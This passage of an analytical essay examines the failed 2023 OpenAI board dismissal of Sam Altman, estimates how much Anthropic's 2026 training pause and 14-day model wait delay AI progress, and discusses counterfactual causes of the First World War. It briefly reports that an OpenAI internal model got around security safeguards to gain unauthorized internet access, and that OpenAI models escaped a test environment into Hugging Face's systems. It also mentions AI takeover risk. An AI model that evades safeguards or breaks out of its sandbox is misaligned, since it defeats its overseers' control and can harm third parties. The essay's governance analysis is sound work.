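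The directors were pivotal too, because nobody could legally force them to give in. After Sutskever signed the employees' letter, the other three directors were still a majority of the four-person board. In texts that Field describes, Murati told Altman that the letter "wouldn't matter," because the directors didn't care if everyone quit. Sutskever testified that Toner had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Refusing was therefore a real option, but a poor one, because if the employees had carried out their threat, Altman would have led most of the same researchers at Microsoft. The board could still decide whether OpenAI survived, but probably no longer whether Altman would run a leading AI laboratory.

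This depends on how many employees would have left. Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, especially for people with valuable shares in the company. The board never tested the threat, so nobody knows whether 200 people would have left or 700.

### When a decision holds

Aghion and Tirole's model explains how a board can lose control of its choices, but not how an informed board can choose for itself and still fail, because in the model somebody always carries out the project the superior picks.

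Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, defined authority in 1951 as something a boss has only because the worker permits it, and only over the range of actions the worker is willing to accept. He called this range the "area of acceptance." The OpenAI board had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive, but most employees would not accept its doing so.

A decision that needs many people's cooperation can easily fail. If it needs five people who can't be replaced, and each independently has a 90% chance of cooperating, it has a 59% chance of going through (0.9⁵). The OpenAI board needed an acting chief executive to run the company and most of the technical staff to keep working. By contrast, publishing a model's weights (the numbers in a trained AI system) may take only one willing engineer.

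How hard a decision is to undo also matters. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who can start a project without permission, while his superior can stop it only by taking a loss herself. She therefore intervenes only when the project would harm her more than stopping it would. If stopping it means a loss of 10, for example, she accepts a loss of 6 but acts to prevent a loss of 15. They compare this with impeachment, which lets a legislature take power back from a president, but only with great difficulty.

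Altman's dismissal was easy to undo because he was available, no permanent successor had settled in, and the staff he had led was still there. Six months later, a new chief executive might have hired a new team and signed new contracts, and bringing Altman back would have meant another upheaval. But a company can't undo the release of a model's weights once other people have copied them, even if it dismisses whoever approved the release.

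Finally, people put up with a decision they dislike if they have nowhere better to go. Aghion and Tirole leave quitting out of their basic model because any project the superior chooses in it leaves the subordinate at least as well off as no project would. They add that quitting becomes important when the superior's preferred project could seriously harm the subordinate. Many OpenAI employees expected the dismissal to harm them that seriously. Microsoft's offer also meant they could leave without having to find jobs one by one and lose their colleagues.

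President Trump's February 2026 order that federal departments stop using Claude met these conditions much better. Officials carried it out, and each system they moved to another supplier made returning to Claude more expensive. Anthropic could challenge the order in court, but it couldn't offer civil servants equivalent jobs elsewhere.

### What the failed dismissal changed

The directors had said that Altman's conduct kept them from supervising the company. If their aim was to supervise it without him, they failed completely. Whether they achieved better supervision is less clear, because the reversal did not restore the old arrangements.

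Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without their board seats. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers also joined. Altman also had to accept an investigation. He got his board seat back in March 2024, but at the same time OpenAI appointed three more directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created more board committees. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a hotline and extra committees should raise *E*, the chance that the board knows enough to decide for itself. Probably none of this would have happened that winter if the four directors had done nothing.

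It probably did not leave the board with more control. The investigation found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal," and the new directors unanimously backed him. They had also recently seen what could happen if a board tried to dismiss him. The new board may be better informed than the old one but less willing to act. The hotline and committees matter only if the directors would act on what they learned.

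OpenAI's later course is even harder to trace to anyone's choice that week. In 2025 the company restructured into a more conventional for-profit business, which its nonprofit still governs. Musk sued over the change, and the testimony about Altman's dismissal comes largely from that case. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that a jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. It puts the company's value at $852 billion.

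It is unclear whether the old board would have prevented the restructuring if it had never dismissed Altman. Toner and McCauley might have resisted it, but Sutskever might not have. He told the court that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). But by then he held a stake in the company that he valued at about $7 billion, so his testimony is weak evidence of how he would have voted as a director.

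The old board might not have lasted anyway. In October 2023 Toner published an article that praised Anthropic and criticized OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he and Altman had discussed whether she should leave the board, and that at one point he had supported her leaving. A month after the article, Sutskever signed the document dismissing Altman.

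## How far one company's pause delays AI

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic had the authority to order the delay, and unlike the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, the decision has so far held. But a delay at one company may hardly affect when dangerously capable AI arrives.

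Amodei announced the pause in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He explained that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym reposted the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

The *trajectory* is the course of AI development over years, including what people build, when, and under what safeguards. *Pass-through* measures how much of a pause reaches it:

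pass-through = delay to the whole trajectory ÷ length of the pause that caused it

If a 40-day pause makes everything afterward happen 40 days later, the pass-through is 1. If everything happens 4 days later, it is 0.1, or 10%.

The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a six-week delay at Anthropic would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. That is a pass-through of about 5 to 7%. Lifland thinks the modeling slightly underestimates the delay, but even doubling the estimate would leave the pass-through below 15%.

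### What stops and what carries on

A pretraining run turns existing ideas, data and chips into a model. Progress also depends on finding better ideas, and that research continued at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes it as a combination of labor, from people or AI, and the computing power (or "compute") that runs their experiments. One formula, from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is:

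software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Postponing a pretraining run doesn't reduce either quantity, and it may free chips for experiments. If a company uses those chips to increase its experimental compute by 20% for six weeks, then by this formula its research goes almost 9% faster and it gains between three and four days.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post similarly suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time and chips on post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's skills and behavior, as it would have done anyway. In that case the pause would cause little delay. Another reader replied that someone at Anthropic would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause.

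According to a third reader, Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. That could matter more than the postponed run. If the move cut research labor by a tenth (an invented figure), progress would slow by 5% to 6%, and the company would lose more than two days of progress over six weeks. It would keep losing time as long as those researchers stayed off capabilities work.

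The research that continues during a pause also lets a company make up lost time. A training run that starts in January can use methods that researchers worked out in November and December, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls these unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang" and, because of them, prefers delaying the use of new models to delaying their training.

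The company can't recover the help that the new model would have given its researchers during the pause. Suppose the model would have made research 6% faster over a six-week pause. The company then loses 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. The 6% is invented, and the AI Futures Project used a more detailed analysis, but the example shows how a six-week pause can delay progress by only a few days.

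OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was shorter than Anthropic's but covered more of the company's work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and adds that the company stopped evaluating those models too. If all progress at OpenAI had stopped, the delay would have been 11 days, about four times Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's six-week pause. The actual delay was presumably shorter, because the pause covered only the most capable models.

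### When rivals keep going

Dangerous capabilities arrive when the first company reaches them, so a delay at one company changes when they arrive only if that company would have been first.

Suppose Anthropic would have reached some capability 20 days before OpenAI. If a pause costs Anthropic 3 days, the capability arrives 3 days later. If it costs Anthropic 42 days, OpenAI gets there first, and the capability arrives only 20 days later. If Anthropic would have come second anyway, its pause delays nothing. As long as the rivals don't change their plans, the rule for a company in the lead is:

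delay to the trajectory = the company's own delay or its lead, whichever is smaller

The rivals here are like the suppliers that replaced Claude at the Pentagon, except that they were already doing the work.

Lifland's summary gives the delay to "the arrival of dangerous capabilities" without specifying a company. If the 2 to 3 days are a delay to Anthropic's own progress, dangerous capabilities arrive that much later overall only if Anthropic would otherwise have reached them at least that many days before any rival. If they are a delay to the first arrival anywhere, the figure already accounts for rivals.

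Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial," because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. His claim is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a company with a three-month lead gives up almost half of it if its next model comes out six weeks late, even if its progress toward dangerous capabilities slows by only a few days. Close competition also makes a pause more damaging to the company's position and less effective at delaying AI. If a rival were three weeks behind, a company that lost a full six weeks of progress would fall to second place, and the capability would arrive only three weeks later.

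Rivals that see a chance to overtake the paused company might spend more on their next models. But they might also slow down, because they would have less to learn from it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a slowdown across the American industry would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill (train their own models on) and less advanced algorithms to steal. If only Anthropic slowed down, however, Chinese companies could copy OpenAI instead.

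The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out some of these reactions. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the group's forecasting model and reports that it assumes compute grows by about 180% a year, regardless of how AI progresses. If Lifland's estimate uses the same assumption, it doesn't account for a pause reducing the revenue Anthropic uses to buy chips, or shifting that revenue to a competitor.

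ronbodkin also shows how much the forecasts depend on a single assumption. If AI improves more slowly at judging which research results will prove valuable in practice, the forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts moves from June 2027 to February 2029. A 20-month shift doesn't make an estimate of 2 to 3 days meaningless, since that estimate compares two runs of the same model, with and without the pause. But its size still depends on how much each new model speeds up research, which is one of the things forecasters disagree about.

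### A wait for every new model

In the same essay, Amodei announced a second measure, which he described as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He also proposed a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow.

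Lifland estimated the delay to two milestones. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) can automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence using the AI Futures Project's latest model. The table's last column divides each delay by the length of a single pause or wait.

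| Measure | Source | Delay | Delay ÷ one pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining postponed once, by six weeks | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days | 0.05–0.07 |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | SAR: about 2 weeks | 1 |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | TED-AI: about 4 weeks | 2 |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence: 37 days | 2.6 |
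| 60-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence: 126 days | 2.1 |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Lifland | SAR: about 2 months | 0.7–1 |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Lifland | TED-AI: about 3.5–5 months | 1.7–1.8 |

A two-week wait can delay AI by more than two weeks because the company has to wait again after each new model, and the delays add up. A single wait normally delays progress by less than two weeks because, as Gould and Bostock point out, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

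Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, and building a successor always takes the same amount of research. If the researchers could use a new model from the first day, they would finish its successor in 60 days. Under the rule, they spend the first 14 days working at half speed with the old model, which loses them 7 days, so they take 67. The next successor takes 37 days instead of 30, and the one after that takes 22 instead of 15, so after three waits the company is 21 days late.

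The company has lost 21 of the 42 days it spent waiting, which is 1.5 times the length of a single 14-day wait. A pass-through above 1 therefore depends on dividing the total delay by the length of one wait rather than of all the waits combined. TED-AI comes later than SAR, so more waits have added up by then, which helps explain why Lifland expects a longer delay to TED-AI.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a simpler estimate. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would appear before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, and that no progress would happen during the waits. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate, although they also counted a 14-day wait. The gap is probably due partly to his assumption that research stops completely during the waits. He made that assumption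 to be generous to Amodei, and still found the offer hopelessly inadequate.

These estimates depend on which companies follow the rule. Amodei proposed the 60-to-90-day wait as a law for frontier AI companies, and Gould and Bostock describe it as a proposal for AI companies in general, so their 126-day estimate makes most sense as the effect of a rule that all the leading companies follow. Only Anthropic has committed to the 14-day wait. The delays of two weeks, four weeks and 37 days would apply to AI development as a whole only if Anthropic's closest rivals also waited, or if Anthropic were so far ahead that they didn't matter. Otherwise, the size of Anthropic's lead limits the delay, as it does for a single pause.

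Anthropic would also have to keep the rule in place. In his figures for the 14-day wait, Lifland assumes that it lasts throughout takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development, but a company can end an experiment whenever it likes. For the longer wait, he assumed that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he called generous. If the rule covered only major new models, a company could improve its research assistants through a series of small upgrades. To prevent this, annawang proposes starting a new wait whenever any version of a model is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of the exact weights with an auditor, so it couldn't quietly swap in a better version.

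### Effects beyond the calendar

Pass-through measures only timing. Anthropic delayed the run mainly to make its weights harder to steal and its next model better aligned. If it succeeds, those improvements may matter even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

A pause may also influence people outside the company. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top," in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition pushes others to copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

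This is Dario Amodei's account of his own company, and a six-week delay in training sets a rival back more than adopting most practices that impress recruits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice only because they want a job at Anthropic. He also argues that a company at the front of the field draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top.

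The best-documented influence between the companies ran from OpenAI to Anthropic. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development, before its September pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had convinced him AI companies must slow down, the incident and how quickly AI was beginning to speed up its own development. The accident may therefore have slowed Anthropic more than any example OpenAI meant to set.

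Even a small influence on other companies could delay AI more than the pause itself. If Anthropic's decision raised the probability of a one-year slowdown across the industry by 2 percentage points, it would add about a week to the expected delay, more than twice what Lifland estimates for the pause alone. Nobody knows the true effect on that probability, and it could be negative. If Anthropic lost customers because of the pause, other executives might decide never to pause.

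According to Häggström, Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks this is plainly wrong, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay, whatever others do. But a company that has already given up everything it could offer has less to trade for its rivals' restraint, so it may have reason to hold something back. That reason is only as strong as the chance of a deal. If there is no deal, Anthropic will have passed up a delay, though its lead would have limited how much that delay slowed anyone else.

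Lifland also values the 14-day wait as practice. Anthropic's staff will have to decide which research counts as improving capabilities and which models count as advances, and a law with a longer wait would raise the same problems.

### Slowing down together

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier." The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network,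 who had talked to many of them, said they were concerned about how the technology was advancing but didn't want a pause.

The think tank IFP, which later counted more than 1,300 signatories, breaks their case into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be seriously risky, and having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. IFP found evidence of rapid progress toward automation, but found it much less certain how far automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be.

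The experts Nolan cites say the signatories turned to government because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals. The companies therefore want rules that bind everyone at once and a neutral body to check that they comply. In the example of the 20-day lead, if both Anthropic and OpenAI lose 42 days and no third company is close behind, the capability arrives 42 days later instead of 20, and Anthropic keeps its lead.

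However, coordinating a pause in training doesn't stop research from continuing during it. If every company postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks but otherwise carried on as usual, each might lose only a few days, and the pass-through could stay close to Lifland's 5 to 7%. An effective agreement would have to limit the research itself or the use of new models in it.

A pause also faces political obstacles. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause." Parrack (2026) disagrees in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. He also argues that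 compute will matter more as AI takes over research and other work. This argument is less reassuring for a single company considering a pause, because its closest rivals are also American.

Amodei hopes that slowing down could provide "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not achieve this, since even the 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only about four months in their results. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute. In its example, a company starts out using 64% for this research. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting this to 15% would roughly halve the speed of software progress while the cap lasted, if research labor stayed the same. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the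 intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They expect that even this delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

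## Triggers and underlying causes in 1914

Historians can't rerun 1914 the way forecasters can rerun a model of AI progress with a pause left out. To judge whether an event changed the course of history, they have to argue about what would have happened without it, and they have argued at length about the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand.

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. A month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and within another week Germany, Russia, France and Britain were at war too.

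The plot nearly failed. That morning another conspirator had thrown a bomb at the archduke's car, but it rolled off the folded roof and exploded under the car behind. Franz Ferdinand carried on to the city hall, then set out to visit an officer wounded by the bomb. The lead car took a wrong turn, the archduke's driver began to follow, and a general told him to stop and back up. Princip was standing at that corner. The archduke could easily have gone home alive, but it is much less clear whether Europe would have stayed at peace.

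### Streetcars

In February 1965 Vietcong fighters attacked a barracks of American military advisers at Pleiku, in South Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a memo urging sustained bombing of North Vietnam in response, and the bombing began within weeks. Bundy didn't think the attack was a turning point in the Vietnam War, though it looks like one. He explained that "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one, another will come along shortly" (quoted in Levy, 2015, *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*).

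The Vietcong attacked often, and Bundy needed only one attack at the right moment to persuade the President. Levy adds that the United States could also have provoked an attack instead of waiting for one.

Many historians see Sarajevo in the same way. The British historian F. H. Hinsley held that if this crisis had not started a great war, another would have done so before long. The murder would then be a case of pre-emption, but one that is harder to establish than the earlier example of two AI laboratories, in which Alder's rival Birch had a product and a launch date. Nobody can name the crisis that would have started the war in 1915 or 1916, so anyone who believes there would have been one has to infer it from the state of Europe.

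### Why it had to be this trigger

Richard Ned Lebow, another political scientist, disputes Hinsley's view in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005), a collection of essays on the outbreak of the First World War and the end of the Cold War. He accepts that Europe was prone to war in 1914, but he traces the danger to three largely separate developments that happened to become critical at the same time.

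Germany feared a war on two fronts. Its Schlieffen Plan was to defeat France before Russia could bring its armies forward. But Russia was improving its railways and army so quickly that German generals expected the plan to be useless by 1916 or 1917. Austria-Hungary feared Serbia, which had doubled its territory and population in the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. Russia had backed down when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, and its leaders had resolved not to back down again.

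Lebow sees no particular reason why the German and Austrian fears should have become acute at the same time. Italy seized Tripoli from the Ottoman Empire in 1911, though many Italians had opposed the venture, and the Balkan Wars followed. Without the seizure, Serbia might not have alarmed Vienna until years later. Lebow argues that if the two countries' fears had peaked even two years apart, Austria would have been less intent on destroying Serbia or Germany less willing to encourage Austria.

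Even then, the war needed a trigger, and Lebow thinks few events would have served as one. He lists six effects of Franz Ferdinand's murder. It convinced Austrian leaders that a mild response would invite more attacks. It outraged the Austrian and German emperors. It removed the man in Vienna who argued most strongly for peace. It may have persuaded the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, that war was now worth risking. It helped him win over the Social Democrats, because Germany could appear as a bystander attacked by Russia. It also let him and Kaiser Wilhelm II approach war in small steps, beginning with a promise to back Austria, so they never had to see themselves as starting one.

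The point about the Social Democrats has the best evidence, because some of it dates from before the murder. In February 1913 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, discouraged his Austrian counterpart from attacking Serbia, warning that Germans would not support a war that Austria had provoked against an apparently conciliatory opponent. Some pretexts for war were therefore not good enough. But Lebow calls all six effects probably necessary, which seems too strong. He says only that the murder may have changed the chancellor's mind, and almost any event looks uniquely suited to its consequences if a historian describes it closely enough afterward.

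Lebow argues that if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had lived, Europe might have reached 1917 at peace, and the pressure for war might then have eased. The German generals would have had to replace the Schlieffen Plan with a defensive strategy, which would have removed their reason to strike first. Franz Ferdinand would have become emperor when Franz Josef died in 1916 and tried to reduce Hungary's power, perhaps bringing the empire close to civil war and leaving it unable to attack Serbia. Russia might have been busy with a revolution. Lebow also doubts that any other country would have started a general war, citing a German foreign minister's remark in 1910 that if Germany didn't conjure up a war, nobody else would.

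### Whether another would have come

Levy finds most of this convincing but rejects the conclusion. German generals had worked out that their chance of winning would be gone by about 1917, which was why they wanted to fight soon. In his chapter of Goertz and Levy, Levy argues that the generals would have pressed the government to find another opportunity for war before it was too late. Lebow's peaceful 1917 was therefore very unlikely to arrive.

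Lebow's best answer is that the generals had been asking for war for years. Moltke pleaded for it in several crises between 1905 and 1914, and the politicians refused him each time until July 1914. The politicians would have needed a pretext that they and the Social Democrats could accept, and a stronger desire for war would not have given them one. But a government that is running out of time may settle for a weaker pretext. Lebow himself points out that Hitler in 1939 and Johnson in 1964 invented pretexts when their opponents failed to provide them.

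William Thompson, also a political scientist, objects to drawing general lessons about triggers from 1914. He compares the underlying causes of war to dry firewood. A fire needs someone to light it, but dry wood catches fire more often than wet wood, and a theory can explain why without predicting who will strike the match. Europe in 1914 had many rivalries at once, any of which could produce an incident, so some trigger was likely even if this particular one was not.

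One of Thompson's examples is the war between Britain and Spain that began in 1739. A British captain named Jenkins had brought his severed ear to Parliament in a pickle jar as proof of Spanish brutality. Thompson doubts that Britain would have stayed at peace if Jenkins had kept his ear, because some British leaders were already looking for a chance to expand in the Caribbean. But he concedes that the ear was more than an interchangeable trigger, because it helped overcome the government's reluctance to fight. He thinks the Sarajevo assassination may have worked similarly, by removing an influential opponent of war.

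Thompson mainly objects that nobody can measure how much triggers matter from one case. A researcher would need to study many wars and many tense periods that ended peacefully. If wars often followed the same underlying conditions without any notable trigger, triggers could hardly be necessary. If a trigger nearly always turned up when the conditions were right, researchers could reasonably assume that one always will. Lebow replies that such a study could mislead, because it would count a period as peaceful even if only the lack of a trigger had prevented war. He wants researchers to record triggers separately, which is difficult when nobody knows in advance what would have counted as one.

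Thompson is probably right that rivalries produce incidents regularly. But an average over many rivalries can't tell anyone whether a suitable incident would have occurred in the three years that German generals thought they had left. The disagreement about 1914 depends on two quantities. If the conditions for war last *n* years, and in each year there is a probability *s* that an incident arises and the powers go to war over it, then:

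P(war without the murder) = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

The following probabilities are invented:

| Chance of war each year | Years the conditions last | Chance of war without the murder |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 27% |
| 50% | 3 | 88% |
| 10%, then 30%, then 60% | 3 | 75% |
| 10% | 10 | 65% |

The murder made more difference where the final figure is lower. Lebow's argument fits the first row, with few suitable triggers and a short period of danger. The many rivalries Thompson describes suggest something closer to the second row. In the third, Germany grows more willing to use or create a pretext as its deadline approaches, as Levy expects. The last row shows that war can still be likely when triggers are rare, if the danger doesn't fade.

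The historian Paul Schroeder asked what would have had to happen for peace to continue, rather than what would have happened without one cause of the war. According to the editors' introduction to Goertz and Levy's volume, he concluded that leaders could hardly have done everything necessary, given the rules by which the great powers conducted foreign policy. In Levy's summary of the argument, avoiding war required too many changes, each of them too difficult.

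If Schroeder is right, the murder resembles one vote in a lopsided majority, in that war would have come without it. His conclusion applies better to a general war at some point than to the war that began that August. Had the archduke survived, the great powers would have been no more cooperative, but they would have had no reason to fight over Sarajevo that summer.

### The crises that ended peacefully

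Anyone who claims that war was unavoidable has to explain why Europe had avoided it for so long. Mulligan, in *First World War*, asks why a general war did not break out much earlier if the international system was so militarized. The great powers of Europe did not fight one another between 1871 and 1914. A defender of Schroeder could reply that relations between them had worsened by the end of that period, but they got through several of the most dangerous crises in its last two years without going to war with one another.

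*Why 1914 but Not Before?* (Levy and Mulligan, 2021) compares the July Crisis, the weeks of diplomacy between the assassination of Franz Ferdinand and the war, with three Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913. Lebow records that Austria-Hungary considered attacking Serbia in December 1912, in the spring of 1913 and again that October, and decided against it each time. The alliances and most of the rivalries were the same as in 1914. Occasions for war had arisen about twice a year, and the great powers had not gone to war over any of them.

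Levy and Mulligan argue that the murder of Franz Ferdinand both supplied a pretext and removed Vienna's strongest advocate of peace. He was not the formal decider, since a declaration of war needed the approval of Emperor Franz Josef, who reigned before and after the murder. But Franz Ferdinand was inspector general of the armed forces and had contacts throughout the army, and according to Lebow, his opinion on defense counted for almost as much as the emperor's. He thought that attacking Serbia would bring in Russia, and that a war with Russia could destroy the monarchy he was about to inherit.

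The historian Samuel Williamson suggested a way to separate the effect of losing the archduke from the effect of having a pretext for war. He imagined that Princip had instead killed Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, who was riding with the archduke. Austria would still have had an outrage to avenge, but Franz Ferdinand would have been alive to argue against war. Hungary's prime minister, István Tisza, also opposed war in early July. The two men disliked each other and rarely agreed, so their joint opposition would have carried weight with the emperor. Austria would probably have consulted Germany through Franz Ferdinand, who knew the kaiser well, instead of sending an envoy from the hawkish foreign ministry.

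The comparison is imperfect because Potiorek himself favored war, so his death would have weakened the war party, and because the murder of a governor is a smaller provocation than the murder of an heir. But it suggests that the same attack could have led to a different decision if a different person had survived.

The earlier crises don't prove that the archduke's absence made the difference in 1914, because other things had also changed. Germany had supported diplomatic solutions in 1912 and 1913, but in July 1914 it urged Austria on. Russia's military improvements were also further along. The war required both Vienna's decision and Berlin's support, so a change in either capital could have been pivotal. The comparison does more damage to the streetcar theory, which depends on crises leading to war, because the recent ones had not. Levy seems to have taken this seriously. In 2015 he thought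 Germany would in all likelihood still have brought about the war, but his article with Mulligan leaves the question more open.

### Rules for imagining a different past

Counterfactual arguments are easy to abuse. The historian E. H. Carr dismissed them as "parlour games," and believers in chance and believers in deep causes both tend to imagine an alternative past that supports their view. Levy therefore sets out criteria for a sound counterfactual.

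A counterfactual should change something small and plausible. A failed assassination in 1914 is close to ideal, because failure was more likely than success beforehand. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a poor choice, because whatever had made the country democratic would have changed much else. A historian who imagines a leader choosing differently should also ask why he didn't, since a different choice is a small change if a message went astray but a large one if he rejected the option because he thought its drawbacks were too great.

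Schroeder objected that small hypothetical changes alter too little to explain much, and that large ones alter too much. Levy replied that a small change can have large effects, and that it is also useful to learn when it would have had none. His example was the American presidential election of 2000, in which a few disputed ballots in Florida could have made Al Gore president. The political scientist Frank Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers and the intelligence they would have received, and concluded that Gore would probably have invaded Iraq, as George W. Bush did. Other scholars dispute this conclusion, but Harvey specified what they would have to disprove.

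The chain of events should be short, because every extra step makes the prediction less certain. Lebow's essay illustrates this with two versions of a twentieth century without the First World War. In one, Europe grows rich and mostly democratic, and in the other, a German-led bloc faces Britain and America in a nuclear cold war. He thinks either could have happened, so we could predict very little about 1960 from the archduke's survival.

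The side-assumptions must be consistent with one another. The economist Robert Fogel tried to calculate how the American economy would have grown without railroads, and assumed people would have developed other technologies, including the automobile, to replace them. The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that a country able to build automobiles could also have built railroads. Lebow's peaceful 1917 has a similar weakness. He expects Franz Ferdinand's quarrel with Hungary to keep Austria from starting a war, but he says Germany took risks in 1914 partly out of fear over its main ally's decline. A near civil war in Austria-Hungary would have made that fear worse.

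Levy also asks whether anything would have returned history to its original course. Another incident might do so by chance, or people who wanted the original outcome might bring it about some other way. Lebow's argument is weakest here, because he gives the generals three more years and assumes they fail to use them. His opponents must meet the same criterion by saying which pretext Germany would have used and why the chancellor would have accepted it after refusing others.

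A counterfactual cannot be tested directly, so Levy recommends comparing it with its strongest rival, using evidence about what the people involved believed and intended. The general claims behind the counterfactual should also hold in other cases that historians can observe.

### Causes that raise the odds

An event can be a but-for cause of an outcome and still explain almost nothing about it. If Princip would otherwise have had no second chance, the driver's wrong turn was as much a but-for cause of the war as the murder was. But knowing about the wrong turn doesn't help governments prevent other wars.

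The German sociologist Max Weber had worked on this problem a few years before the war. He borrowed from the physiologist Johannes von Kries the idea of an *adequate cause*, one that raises the chance of that kind of outcome in general. In von Kries's example, a coachman falls asleep and leaves the road, and lightning strikes his passenger. The passenger would have lived if the coachman had stayed awake, but sleeping coachmen don't make lightning more likely. If the coach had overturned instead, the coachman's sleep would have been an adequate cause of the injury. (The delayed train that met a flood, in the first section, is the same kind of case as the lightning.)

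Weber applied the idea to two shots in Berlin in March 1848 that set off street fighting. He reasoned that if the political situation would very probably have led to a revolution anyway, then the situation was the revolution's adequate cause and the shots were incidental.

By this standard the wrong turn is not an adequate cause of the war. The murder is a better candidate, because killing the heir to an empire that is already considering war with its neighbor makes war more likely across many versions of 1914. Whether the murder qualifies depends on how much of the background its description includes. Killing a prominent person may have little effect on the chance of war in most places and years, a question economists have studied by comparing successful assassinations with failed attempts. More specifically, the murder removed the chief opponent of a war from a divided government, which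 would raise the odds of war even if it happened somewhere other than Sarajevo.

An event can therefore be pivotal without being an adequate cause, or the reverse. The wrong turn helps explain why the war came in August 1914, but someone trying to prevent the next war would find it more useful to know which people are restraining their governments and what would happen if they were gone.

### A test for turning points

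Together these arguments give a test for any event that people describe as a turning point:

1. State what would have happened in place of the event, and choose the smallest plausible change that removes it. Specify the outcome and a date by which it counts.
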